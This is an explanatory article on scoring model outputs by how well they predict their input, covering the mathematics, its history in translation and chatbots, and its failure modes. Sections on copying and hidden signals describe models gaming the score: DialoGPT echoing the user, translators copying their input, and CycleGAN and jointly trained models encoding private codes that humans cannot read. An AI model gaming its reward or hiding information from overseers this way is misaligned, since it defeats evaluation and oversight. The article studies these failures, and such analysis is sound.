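# Judging a model's output by how well it predicts the input: reverse likelihood, round-trip checks and how they fail

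## What does it mean to judge an output by how well it predicts its input?

Reverse scoring judges an output by giving a model that output alone and measuring how well the model predicts the input, such as the question behind an answer or the French sentence behind an English translation. An answer scores high if the question is easy to work out from it, and low if it could have followed almost any question. Developers usually evaluate outputs by having a person read them, comparing them with reference answers, or prompting another model to grade them, but reverse scoring requires none of these. Researchers have used such scores to choose among several outputs, to test translation systems and to train models.

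### Forward and reverse models

A conditional language model assigns a probability to every possible output y given an input x, written p(y|x). It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model gives a probability to the first token, then to the second token given the first, and so on to the end. The probability of the whole string is the product:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

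Multiplying several hundred probabilities below one soon gives a result so small that a computer rounds it to zero. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so in practice one adds the log probabilities of the tokens. A token the model predicted with certainty adds zero to the sum, and one it gave a low probability adds a large negative number.

The forward model produces y from x. The reverse model predicts x from y, with probabilities q(x|y). One way to get a reverse model is to train a separate network on the same pairs with the two sides swapped. *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) uses two others. One is an ordinary model prompted to generate a question that would result in a given answer. The other is a model trained from scratch on text in reverse order, which reads an answer from its last word to its first and then predicts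 the question, also from last word to first.

### One question, two answers

Suppose there are two candidate answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The scattering answer is "Air scatters the short wavelengths in sunlight far more than the long ones, so blue light reaches the eye from every direction." The yeast answer is "Yeast gives off gas, and the dough traps it and swells." Both are true and in decent English, but only the scattering answer relates to the sky.

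The most direct way to use a reverse model is to have it score the original question. It sees one of the answers and gives a probability to each word that the user really wrote. With invented but plausible figures, and each word counted as one token:

| Answer shown | Why | is | the | sky | blue | Product | Sum of natural logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.097 | −2.33 |
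| Yeast | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.0000018 | −13.23 |

The last column is the reverse likelihood, log q(x|y). Most of the gap comes from the word "sky", which is easy to predict from the scattering answer and very hard to predict from the yeast answer.

In a round trip, the reverse model writes out an input x', and a similarity measure compares x' with x, so no probabilities are needed. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) does this by prompting a model for the instruction most likely to have produced the response. It measures similarity with the F1 score, which combines the share of words in x' that also occur in x with the share of words in x that also occur in x'. Suppose the scattering answer yields "Why does the sky look blue?" Four words match, out of six in x' and five in x, so F1 is 0.73. The yeast answer might yield "Why does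 bread rise?", where only "why" matches and F1 is 0.22. The round trip works with any model that returns text, including commercial ones that don't provide probabilities. However, the score depends on the similarity measure. The reconstructed question about the sky is as good as the original but still loses about a quarter of the marks, because it has "does" and "look" in place of "is".

A system can use either score for best-of-N selection, in which the forward model samples N outputs for the same input and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the forward model, so best-of-N can only return outputs the model could already produce.

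Either score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the model. The model samples outputs, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. *Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2016) used the reverse likelihood as a reward for translation between English and French, with a small second reward for fluent wording. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) uses the round trip. Its model translates English sentences into languages such as Wolof and Central Aymara and back again, and the reward counts the runs of characters that the returned sentence shares with the original. The training algorithm subtracts from each reward the average for all outputs sampled from the same input, then divides the result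 by the standard deviation of those rewards. If the scattering and yeast answers were the whole sample, their adjusted rewards would be +1 and −1 with either score.

Training on any score can carry a model a long way from ordinary language. The usual brake is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write π for the model in training and p for the forward model as it stood at the start. Training then maximizes

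average reward − β × KL(π‖p), where KL(π‖p) is the average of log π(y|x) − log p(y|x)

Both averages are over outputs sampled from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when π and p agree, and it grows as π shifts probability onto outputs that p would rarely produce. The optimal π is proportional to p(y|x) × exp(reward/β). With the log of the reverse likelihood as the reward, that becomes p(y|x) × q(x|y)^(1/β). If the forward model had assigned equal probability to the two answers about the sky, the trained model would favor the scattering answer by 54,000 to 1 with β at 1, and by about 3 to 1 with β at 10.

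Yerram and colleagues give the same form for a fixed cap on the divergence. They note that rewarding a model with its own forward probability only shifts more probability to the outputs it already ranked highest, whereas rewarding it with the reverse likelihood can change the ranking. They didn't train a model this way, but used best-of-N, which under certain assumptions comes close to the same optimum.

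### Why the question should be guessable

The case for judging an output by how well it predicts its input rests on the intuition that a good answer should let a reader guess the question. Wang and colleagues state this intuition for responses that are long enough and rich enough in context. It is persuasive for those, because few other requests could have led to the same detailed reply. In their data, Wang and colleagues found no two different instructions with the same response.

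Reconstructing the instruction can reveal more than whether a reply is on topic. If the reply leaves out half of what the user wanted, the reconstructed instruction tends to lack that half, and if the reply adds something nobody requested, the reconstruction tends to include an extra demand. It can sometimes reveal a factual error too. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the user asks which animal symbolizes the United States, and the answer "pandas" leads the reverse model to a question about China. The reverse model only has to match questions with answers, not apply a standard of good writing, and Wang and colleagues suspect that small models are better at this matching than at judging.

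Such a score directly measures recoverability, which is how well a given reverse model can regenerate the input x from the output y. A stronger or differently trained reverse model may recover more from the same output. Recoverability is different from faithfulness: an output is faithful if a competent human would read it as saying what the input requires and nothing false about the input. Quality is broader still and includes everything a user wants, such as usefulness, suitable length and fluency.

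An answer can have some of these three properties without the others. "The sky is blue because it reflects the sea" is false, but a reverse model can still recover the question from it. "Twelve" is a faithful and sufficient answer to "What is five plus seven?", but nobody could guess the question from it. A page of scattering equations may be faithful and make the question obvious, but it is a poor answer for a six-year-old.

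Wang and colleagues drew such a boundary when they removed from their main benchmark a set of one-word answers and a set of unsafe requests that a model ought to refuse. A good refusal may reveal very little of the request, while full compliance reveals nearly all of it, so they suggest inverting the score for unsafe requests. That works only if some other method has already sorted the requests into safe and unsafe.

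### Where the idea came from

The mathematics comes from work on telegraph and telephone signals. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon described a receiver that has to reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. He measured the information lost as "equivocation", the average uncertainty about what the sender transmitted that remains after the signal arrives. In his example, a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The loss is 81 bits a second, more than the ten or so wrong digits, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. Shannon set meaning aside from the start as "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

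Warren Weaver proposed in 1949 to treat translation with the same tools, but the computers of the time were far too weak. An IBM group took the proposal up four decades later. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, treated the text in front of the system as the garbled form of a sentence in the other language, and set out to recover that sentence. For a French input x and English candidates y, Bayes' theorem gives

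p(y|x) = p(y) × q(x|y) / p(x)

and since p(x) is the same for every candidate, the system looks for the English sentence with the largest p(y) × q(x|y). Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), explained why it needs both factors. Their reverse model gave a high probability to any English string with the right words in roughly the right places, grammatical or not. The other factor, an ordinary language model of English, favored well-formed sentences whatever the French was. So the reverse likelihood came into language technology with a partner that made up for its blindness to bad English. Much of the later work drops that partner, or relies on the forward model to have produced decent sentences in the first place.

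The round-trip check has a separate, more practical origin. By the 1960s, psychologists who needed the same questionnaire in two languages had one bilingual person translate it and another, who had not seen the original, translate it back. Attia and Fikri recount that Huang suggested the check in 1990 to users of translation software who could not read the target language. Its old name, back-translation, now causes some confusion because in machine translation the term mostly refers to a way of making training data. A model translates real target-language sentences into synthetic source sentences, and a forward model then trains on the pairs. This method does not compare an input with its reconstruction.

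Reverse scoring of open-ended text began with a complaint about chatbots. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles and looked at the replies it found most probable. For "what is your name?" the winner was "I don't know", with an average log probability of −0.91 per token. "My name is Robert" came much further down the list, at −1.55. By its own lights the forward model had a point, since "I don't know" is common in film dialogue and can follow nearly any line. Their remedy was to score each reply in both directions:

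(1 − λ) × log p(y|x) + λ × log q(x|y)

They derived this from the mutual information between message and reply, where λ weights the reverse direction. A bland reply scores poorly on the second term. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017) explain in *Learning to Decode for Future Success* that a generic reply is easy to produce for any message, but the message is much harder to guess from a generic reply.

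The reverse term can't be computed until the reply is complete, so Li and colleagues first had the forward model generate a long list of candidates and then reranked it. On 1,000 Twitter messages, human judges preferred the reranked replies to the ordinary model's by a mean margin of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). This gain is modest, and the judges were instructed to prefer specific replies to generic ones, which is the same property the score rewards. Judges separately rated the reranked system's overall quality at 3.84 out of 5, but they rated no other system this way, so the figure has no baseline.

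Four years later, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) dropped the forward term from reranking in *DialoGPT*, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges. They sampled 16 replies and kept the one from which a reverse model could best predict the user's message. Choosing replies this way made the conversation more varied and informative, but using the same score as a training reward produced a model that just repeated the user's message.

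## What does the reverse likelihood measure?

Bayes' theorem gives the exact difference between ranking outputs by reverse likelihood and ranking them by forward probability. Suppose for now that the forward and reverse models are both perfect, so that they share one joint distribution, a probability for every pair of input and output. The reverse model's q(x|y) is then the true conditional probability p(x|y). One can work out the probability of a pair by starting from the input or from the output, and the two results must agree:

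p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y)

Dividing by p(y) and taking logarithms gives

log p(x|y) = log p(y|x) − log p(y) + log p(x)

Here p(x) is how common the input is, and p(y) is how common the output is regardless of the input. As in machine translation, log p(x) is the same for every candidate and can't change the ranking. The remaining part, log p(y|x) − log p(y), is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Robert Fano introduced in 1961. It measures how much more probable the output is with this input than in general. Ranking outputs by reverse likelihood is therefore the same as ranking them by PMI. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) uses this equivalence to score multiple-choice answers by the probability of the question given each answer, a method it calls "scoring-by-premise".

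Bayes' theorem is often shortened to say that p(x|y) is proportional to p(y|x) × p(x). *LEDOM* (Yin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents language models trained to predict text from right to left, introduces its reverse score this way. The short form is correct when y is fixed, for instance when comparing several questions that could have led to a given answer. But p(y) differs between candidate outputs, so a comparison of outputs has to include it. If p(y) could be left out, the forward and reverse models would rank every list of outputs identically, and there would be no point in having both. *LEDOM* does restore p(y) when deriving the score it uses.

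How common an output is "in general" depends on which inputs you consider. "Your refund is on its way" reveals a lot about the prompt if it comes from a general chatbot, but at a refunds desk it could follow almost any message. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) defines p(y) as the average of p(y|x) over the prompts a model would itself produce, and approximates it by the output's probability after an empty prompt. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of p(y) from GPT-2 and GPT-3 "vary wildly", so they instead use the output's probability after a short phrase typical of the task, such as "because" when the options are possible causes. A reverse model needs no separate estimate of p(y), but its results still depend on the inputs in its training data. If it was trained only on refund requests, it will recover little about the input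 from a reply about a refund.

### Three replies to one message

Suppose a user writes "My flight to Lisbon was canceled. What can I do?" and the system has three candidate replies. The bland reply is "I'm not sure, sorry." The good one is "Ask the airline to rebook you or refund the fare." The garbled one is "Lisbon flight canceled airline what do canceled." All the probabilities in this example are invented. Let p(x), the probability of the user's message, be 0.0005, which is far too high for a real message but keeps the numbers readable.

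| Reply | p(y\|x) | p(y) | p(y\|x) / p(y) | Reverse likelihood p(x\|y) | Geometric mean of p(y\|x) and p(x\|y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0032 |
| Good | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.0224 |
| Garbled | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.0022 |

The bland reply is equally probable after every message, so seeing it leaves the probability of this message at 0.0005. Forward scoring still ranks the bland reply above the good one, because the bland reply is twice as probable given the message.

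Reverse scoring ranks the garbled string above the good reply. The forward model gives the string only a thousandth of the good reply's probability, but the string is also ten thousand times rarer in general, so dividing by p(y) makes its score ten times higher. Almost nobody would write those words in that order, but if somebody did, a canceled flight to Lisbon would be a likely reason.

The reverse likelihood removes the reward for bland replies and adds one for rare replies. Both effects come from the term −log p(y), which depends only on how rare a reply is, so it rewards a broken reply as much as an equally rare specific one.

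In *System X*, Bukhari, Khalid and Aamir (2026) show how much correcting for blandness can help. They had a small customer-service model choose, from 100 candidates, the message a human agent had actually sent next. Ranking by average log probability per token favored stock lines such as "is there anything else I can help you with?" and put the right message first in 2.2% of 500 cases, compared with 1% for random guessing. When they subtracted each candidate's log probability after an empty conversation, the figure rose to 15.0%. Some of the gain may have another cause, because the corrected score used whole-message totals rather than per-token averages. The test also favored PMI, because the candidates were all agents' messages from real dialogues and so included little garbled text that PMI could score too highly.

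Rarity can mislead even when every candidate is well formed. If the output is a hypothesis and the input is the evidence, the reverse likelihood measures how well the hypothesis explains the evidence but leaves out how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) applies a PMI score to medical diagnosis, where x is a patient's account and y is a candidate diagnosis. The score subtracts α × log p(y) from the forward score, with both averaged per token. The paper sets α to 1 and warns that a higher value can penalize common but correct diagnoses too heavily. But at 1 the base rate has already dropped out, apart from the effect of averaging. If a cold and a rare infection explain a cough equally well, they get equal scores, although the patient almost certainly has a cold.

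### Mixing the two directions

The geometric mean in the last column of the table picks the good reply, the only one with a respectable score in both directions. It ranks replies in the same way as the two-way score of Li and colleagues, the chatbot researchers of 2015, with equal weights. Substituting the Bayes identity into that score gives

(1 − λ) × log p(y|x) + λ × log p(x|y) = log p(y|x) − λ × log p(y) + λ × log p(x)

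and the last term is again the same for every candidate. The two-way score is thus the forward score with an adjustable penalty for being common. At λ = 0 it ranks by forward probability, and at λ = 1 by PMI. In the example, the good reply wins for any λ between about 0.13 and 0.75. The bland reply wins below that range and the garbled one above it. The range depends on the candidates, and a list with a still rarer and more telling piece of garbage would have a narrower one.

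Besides reranking with a reverse model, Li and colleagues tried subtracting λ × log p(y) while the forward model was generating, but some of the replies were ungrammatical. They thought that in theory this shouldn't happen with λ below 1, because the forward term ought to penalize an ungrammatical sentence more than the subtraction rewards it. That holds for a sentence unrelated to the input, whose p(y|x) equals its p(y), because its score is then (1 − λ) × log p(y), which falls as the sentence gets rarer. But the argument fails for a string of keywords taken from the input. With λ at 0.8, for example, the garbled reply about Lisbon scores higher than the good one. Li and colleagues solved the problem by applying the penalty only to the first few words of each reply, because they had noticed that the ungrammatical stretches tended to come later.

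The noisy-channel method of early machine translation also combines a reverse model with p(y), but with the opposite sign. Moving one term of the identity to the other side gives

log p(x|y) + log p(y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

Adding log p(y) to the reverse score cancels the penalty for being common and restores the forward ranking. In the example, the products p(x|y) × p(y) are 0.00001 for the bland reply, 0.000005 for the good one and 0.000000005 for the garbled one, so the bland reply ranks first again, with twice the good reply's score.

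Yin and colleagues describe their two-way score as noisy-channel decoding. It includes a reverse model, but it subtracts a multiple of log p(y), whereas the classical method adds log p(y). Adding it favors common sentences, which makes sense in translation because a system has to avoid bad English and hardly any English sentence would pass as a translation of everything. In conversation, a few common replies fit nearly every message, so it makes sense to penalize them by subtracting.

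### What can the second model add?

If the two models shared a joint distribution, the reverse model would hold no information that the forward model lacked, because p(y|x) and p(y) would determine its score. It could still improve a ranking, but only by marking down common outputs. The two training rewards that Yerram and colleagues compared differ in this way. With the forward model's log probability as the reward, the optimal model is proportional to p(y|x)^(1+α), where α depends on the cap on divergence. With the reverse likelihood as the reward, the identity makes the optimal model proportional to p(y|x)^(1+α) / p(y)^α.

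By Bayes' rule, the noisy channel would rank outputs exactly as the forward model does if all the models were perfect, but in practice it does better. Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, had a German–English system produce 50 candidate translations per sentence. Adding a reverse model and a language model to the forward score raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference translations, from 39.3 to 42.8. The whole gain must therefore come from inconsistencies between the models.

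Part of the disagreement comes from differences in training data. A language model needs only text in the output language, and Yee and colleagues trained theirs on 193 million English news sentences, which the forward model could not use directly. *The Neural Noisy Channel* (Yu, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) varied the training data on a headline-writing task. With one million pairs of articles and headlines, plus 2.8 million further headlines for the language model, the noisy channel beat the forward model by 1.4 points on a measure of word overlap. When the forward model could train on all 3.8 million pairs, the lead shrank to 0.3 points, and the forward model was ahead on two related measures.

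Another source is a flaw in how forward models learn. When the output so far makes the next word easy to guess, the model gets little practice in using the input, an effect called explaining away. Yu and colleagues argue that a reverse model avoids this because it has to account for the whole input. But some of the benefit doesn't require a reverse model. When Yee and colleagues instead combined the forward model with a second forward model, BLEU rose to 40.3, presumably because some of the two models' errors canceled out.

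In theory, models that read text backward should assign it the same probability as models that read it forward. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that a sequence has the same total probability whatever order its tokens are predicted in. They trained 27 small models on neuroscience papers, reading the text forward, backward or in a scrambled order. On 9,413 held-out passages, the forward and backward models' scores correlated at 0.995, but the forward models predicted the text slightly better, and their lead grew with model size. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) had already found a small, consistent advantage for forward prediction across languages and model sizes in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*. Luo and colleagues object that the earlier comparison used different tokens for the reversed text, but their own models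 shared one set of tokens and still showed a gap.

A correlation of 0.995 can still leave room for useful disagreement. The passages differ in how predictable they are, and any two competent models will mostly agree on which are hard, so their scores will correlate highly. But reverse scoring compares outputs for a single input, where a small disagreement can decide which output ranks first.

Disagreement helps only if the reverse model is right in some cases where the forward model is wrong. Yin and colleagues report that their forward and reverse models make systematically different errors, but their evidence is thin. Their larger reverse model scored below its forward counterpart on all nine benchmarks they compared, including a trivia test where it scored 39% against 57%. These scores don't show whether the reverse model correctly answered any questions that the forward model missed.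 Showing that would require comparing the two models' answers question by question, but Yin and colleagues rely mainly on selected examples of the reverse model's reasoning.

They also report better mathematics results from reranking with the two-way score, but that score both reweights and adds a second model, so either could explain the gain. One could separate the two by reranking the same candidates with the forward score minus λ × log p(y), using the forward model itself to estimate p(y). Li and colleagues nearly made this comparison. They tested one version of their score with a reverse model and another with the subtraction, which would be equivalent if the models were perfect. The reverse model did better on Twitter conversations, with a BLEU of 5.22 against 4.86, but the subtraction did better on film dialogue, with 1.74 against 1.44. The two versions also searched for replies in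 different ways, so we can't tell from these results what the reverse model contributed.

### No term for truth

Every term in the identity is the probability of some text, and none measures whether the text is true. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might answer "Canberra" or "Sydney". If both answers had the same p(y|x) and the same p(y), they would have the same reverse likelihood. True answers can score higher only if the forward model gives them a higher p(y|x), which the forward score already includes, or if they have a lower p(y), which would mean that false answers are more common in general.

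Yin and colleagues argue that reverse scoring is especially good at telling correct reasoning from invented reasoning. When answers are longer and more varied than questions, it is easier to predict the question from the answer than the answer from the question, and they infer that the reverse score therefore gives a clearer signal. But easy prediction can also weaken the signal. If a correct and an incorrect solution both restate the problem in full, both will score close to the maximum probability of 1, so the score will barely distinguish them.

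They also offer a proof that the two-way score penalizes "hallucinated" answers, meaning ones with made-up content. It assumes that the correct and hallucinated answers have about the same forward probability, and that the hallucinated one has the lower reverse likelihood. The conclusion follows because the reverse likelihood is the only other part of the score. The result therefore depends on the second assumption. By the Bayes identity, if p(y|x) is the same for both answers, the hallucinated one can have a lower reverse likelihood only if its p(y) is higher, which means it has to be the more generic answer.

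Errors sometimes lower the reverse likelihood. In one of their examples, a word problem involves a download that has to restart from the beginning, and the solution the forward model ranks highest ignores the restart. That solution would also fit a simpler and presumably more common problem without a restart, so the original problem is harder to recover from it. But a made-up date or name that would hardly ever appear except in reply to this question can raise the score, because it lowers p(y). An arithmetic slip in the last line of a solution may leave the problem just as easy to recover.

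The identity also doesn't require that a person could understand the output. If the forward and reverse models shared a code that a human reader would miss or misread, an output in that code could score as well as one in plain English.

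## Does recovering the input show that the meaning was kept?

If an English sentence returns intact from a round trip through Finnish, it is tempting to conclude that the Finnish is right. That step, from "the reverse model recovers x from y" to "y is faithful to x", rests on four premises:

1. A faithful output determines its input.
2. An unfaithful output does not.
3. The reverse model reads the output as a competent human would.
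4. The comparison of x with x' tracks meaning.

Good outputs score low when premise 1 fails, and bad outputs score high when premise 2 fails. Either error can occur when premise 3 or 4 fails. All four premises have simple counterexamples.

### Good outputs that many inputs share

Premise 1 fails for bare answers and refusals because many inputs share them. If 1,000 equally common questions have the answer "42", even a perfect reverse model gives each question a probability of 0.001, so the reverse likelihood is −6.9. The longer answer "Six times seven is 42" is no more correct, but its reverse likelihood is close to 0.

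A short summary is good partly because of what it omits. Two long reports of a football match may share the summary "City won 2–1 with a late goal", and nobody could regenerate either report from it. Similarly, a road map leaves out parked cars and roof colors, so many different aerial photographs have the same correct map. A correct map therefore can't score well if the score depends on regenerating the photograph.

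### Wrong outputs that give the input back

If a model asked to translate an English sentence into French returns it unchanged, the original can be recovered perfectly even though nothing was translated. This happens in unsupervised machine translation, which trains without translated sentence pairs. The model translates a sentence into the other language and then learns to regenerate the original from the result. Liu, Chronopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Copying Problem of Unsupervised NMT*, found that the model can instead copy the sentence in both directions. On image captions in English, German and French, 83–89% of the tokens in its translations were copied from the input, and BLEU was between 0.10 and 0.22 on a scale of 100. The same shortcut appeared in DialoGPT, which repeated the user's message after training on the reverse likelihood.

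Liu and colleagues used a small classifier to penalize translations that did not begin in the right language. Copying fell to 5–12%, and BLEU rose to 28–43. But the penalty depends only on the language, not the meaning. When the penalty was weighted at a hundred times the best value, the model still wrote German, but its translation described a man in an orange hat as a woman.

The input can also come back intact even when the output is fluent, in the right language and wrong. Suppose a system translates "Turn left at the church" as "Tournez à droite à l'église", which means "Turn right at the church", and swaps the two directions again on the way back. The round trip restores the original sentence. Write f for a correct translator, g for its inverse and s for the swap. The faulty system produces s(f(x)), and its reverse model undoes the swap before translating, so the result is g(s⁻¹(s(f(x))))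 = x. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, point out that s can be any invertible rearrangement of the outputs. For example, a system that turns pictures of handbags into matching shoes could turn every striped bag into a checkered shoe and every checkered bag into a striped one, and still restore each bag perfectly.

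### A reverse model that repairs mistakes

Suppose a German translation of "Never mix bleach with ammonia" drops the "never". A reverse model that has learned that mixing them is dangerous may well put "never" back, and the round trip then looks perfect.

Better reverse models don't necessarily avoid this, because the repair can be the best possible guess. Suppose 999 of 1,000 English sentences about mixing the two are warnings and one is an instruction, and the forward model drops the negation from one warning in a hundred. About ten warnings and the one instruction then become German instructions to mix. Given one of these German sentences, a perfect reverse model gives a probability of about 91% that the input was a warning. It is probably right about the input, but the German reader still gets dangerous advice.

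The figure depends on how common such mistakes are in the reverse model's training data. If the model was trained on careful human translations that drop a negation once in 100,000 warnings, the probability of a warning falls to about 1%, and the round trip exposes the error. If it was trained on the forward model's outputs, it has learned that model's mistakes and will tend to undo them when translating back.

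A reverse model can also recover text from outputs that mean nothing to a human. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) draws on proofs that, under mild conditions, the numbers a language model computes internally contain exactly the same information as its input text. An algorithm could therefore, in principle, restore a prompt word for word from numbers that nobody can read.

### Matching words instead of meaning

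If a round trip returns the instruction "Take 5 mg of the drug with food each morning" with "50" in place of "5", nine of the ten words match and the word-overlap F1 is 0.9, even though the dose is now ten times too high. A sound paraphrase, "Have a 5 mg dose every morning when you eat", scores only 0.3.

The reverse likelihood also scores one particular wording of the input, even though it doesn't compare two texts. If an output fits ten equally natural phrasings of the same question, each can get at most a tenth of the probability.

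*Learning image-to-image translation using paired and unpaired training samples* (2018) raises the same objection to comparing images pixel by pixel, and instead trains a network to judge whether the reconstruction matches the original. For text, *SemanticZip* (2026) compares units of meaning. A separate model receives only a compressed version of a prompt and lists the "semantic atoms" it finds, and a program matches these against a reference list. This comes closer to comparing meaning, but it loses the advantage of needing no references. *SemanticZip* also acknowledges that the test is circular, because the researchers wrote the list and chose the weights and the matching threshold themselves.

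### A bound on information

These counterexamples have a common explanation. Averaged over many inputs, the reverse likelihood measures how much information about the input the output carries, in whatever form. Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, make this precise with a lower bound:

I(x; y) ≥ H(x) + average of log q(x|y)

The mutual information I(x; y) is the average PMI over all pairs of input and output. Since PMI is log p(x|y) − log p(x), I(x; y) equals the average of log p(x|y) plus H(x). H(x) is the entropy of the inputs, the average of −log p(x), and neither model can change it. Replacing the true conditional probability p(x|y) with q(x|y) can only lower the average log probability, by exactly the mean KL divergence of q from p. So a high average reverse likelihood guarantees that the outputs carry a lot of information about the inputs.

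Since a log probability is at most zero, the bound can't exceed H(x). It equals H(x) when the reverse model always assigns probability 1 to the right input. This requires only a one-to-one code, in which different inputs get different outputs, and a reverse model that has learned which input goes with each output.

For example, a system might translate four equally common driving commands into French: "turn left", "turn right", "stop" and "go on". H(x) is then 2 bits. A "literal" reverse model gives a probability of 0.97 to the command that the French literally means and 0.01 to each of the other three.

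| Forward model | Reverse model | Average log₂ q(x\|y) | Bound in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates correctly | Literal | −0.04 | 1.96 |
| Swaps left and right | Literal | −3.34 | −1.34 |
| Swaps left and right | Retrained on the swapped outputs | 0 | 2 |
| Replaces each command with its own remark about the weather | Retrained on those remarks | 0 | 2 |

The swapped outputs carry the full 2 bits whichever reverse model scores them, so the literal model's −1.34 is a poor estimate of information. That score correctly marks the translation as wrong, but only because the literal model uses the French words' real meanings. Retraining the reverse model makes the estimate more accurate, but the score then no longer shows that the translation is wrong. A correct translator could also reach at most 2 bits with a retrained reverse model, so the score would not favor it over the weather code. If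 the task were only to say whether the car should turn, correct answers would carry 1 bit, and the weather code would score higher.

The average also gives little weight to rare inputs. A forward model that dropped every negation in the bleach example would lose only 0.011 bits per sentence, because a reverse model that always predicted "never" would be right 999 times in 1,000.

Barber and Agakov wanted efficient ways to send information over noisy channels, so they had no reason to mind private codes. In one test, seven on-off units, loosely modeled on neurons, encoded small images of the digits 1 and 8. A decoder reconstructed the images from repeated samples of the units' activity, which no person needed to be able to read.

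### Fixed and jointly trained reverse models

Barber and Agakov's algorithm alternates between improving the forward model and improving the reverse model, holding the other fixed each time. Joint training like this can lead the two models to use words in a way that no human reader does. For example, once both models swap the meanings of "left" and "right", correcting only one of them lowers the score, so neither step will undo the swap.

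A reverse model that stays fixed can't learn a new code, but it may already have weak spots that a forward model can exploit. In an extreme case, *Memory Tokens* (2025) keeps a language model unchanged and trains a single vector that makes it generate a chosen text word for word. A forward model restricted to ordinary words has much less freedom than this, because the vector isn't text. More searching also raises the risk, so thousands of training updates are much more likely to find a weak spot than choosing the best of a few ordinary samples. This is one reason to look for private codes in models trained to explain another model's activations.

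### Hidden signals in maps

The best-known private code appeared in CycleGAN, an image system that learns to convert between two kinds of picture without matched pairs. It trains two networks together, one for each direction. Two more networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated pictures from real ones, which pushes the outputs to look real. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), which introduced the system, explains that realism isn't enough, because a network could assign the target pictures to the inputs at random and still produce a realistic collection. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss, which penalizes any difference between a picture and its round-trip reconstruction.

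In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. When they turned a new photograph into a map and back, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the map showed the roof as plain gray. Boosting the map's contrast revealed a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty. Adding random noise too faint to see, about 3 brightness levels out of 256, to the map altered the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Most of the detail was therefore stored in the faint pattern, not in the visible map.

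Chu and colleagues then held the trained reverse network fixed and altered a map until the network produced a photograph of their choice. This worked with virtually any starting map, and the altered map looked identical to the original. An optimizer can therefore exploit this weakness in the reverse network without any joint training, but joint training made the weakness worse. As CycleGAN trained, smaller alterations were enough to steer the reverse network, which Chu and colleagues describe as "cooperating" in the attack.

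A map with a hidden signal may still be a good map, but *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) shows a case where the visible output is wrong. The paper's CycleGAN turned street scenes from a video game into diagrams that color each object by type. It colored one car as part building and part tree, and then reconstructed the car perfectly from the diagram.

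### Many mappings with the same score

Even a system that encodes everything visibly and satisfies the discriminators could pair the wrong things. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, prove that this is possible whenever the data have a symmetry, a rearrangement that leaves the probability distribution unchanged. If one perfect solution exists, applying the symmetry before translating and undoing it after the return trip gives another. They also prove the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such symmetry. Images have infinitely many symmetries because they vary continuously in size and lighting. For discrete items such as sentences, two with equal probability are enough to create a symmetry.

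Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. The obvious solution was to leave every image unchanged, but the networks tended to permute the digits, for instance turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. The researchers also took a CycleGAN that converted between two types of brain scan and flipped its outputs horizontally. The loss rose only from 0.83 to 1.01, but in one direction of translation, a standard measure of closeness to the true scan fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels.

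Sometimes the data don't determine which mapping is right. In *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation*, de Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari (2019) made one set of images with a 0 on the left or a 1 on the right, and another with a 0 on the right or a 1 on the left. A model can map the first set to the second by changing the digit and keeping its position, or by moving the digit and keeping its identity. CycleGAN learned to change the digit, so it scored 99.9% if that was the task and 0% if the task was to move the digit.

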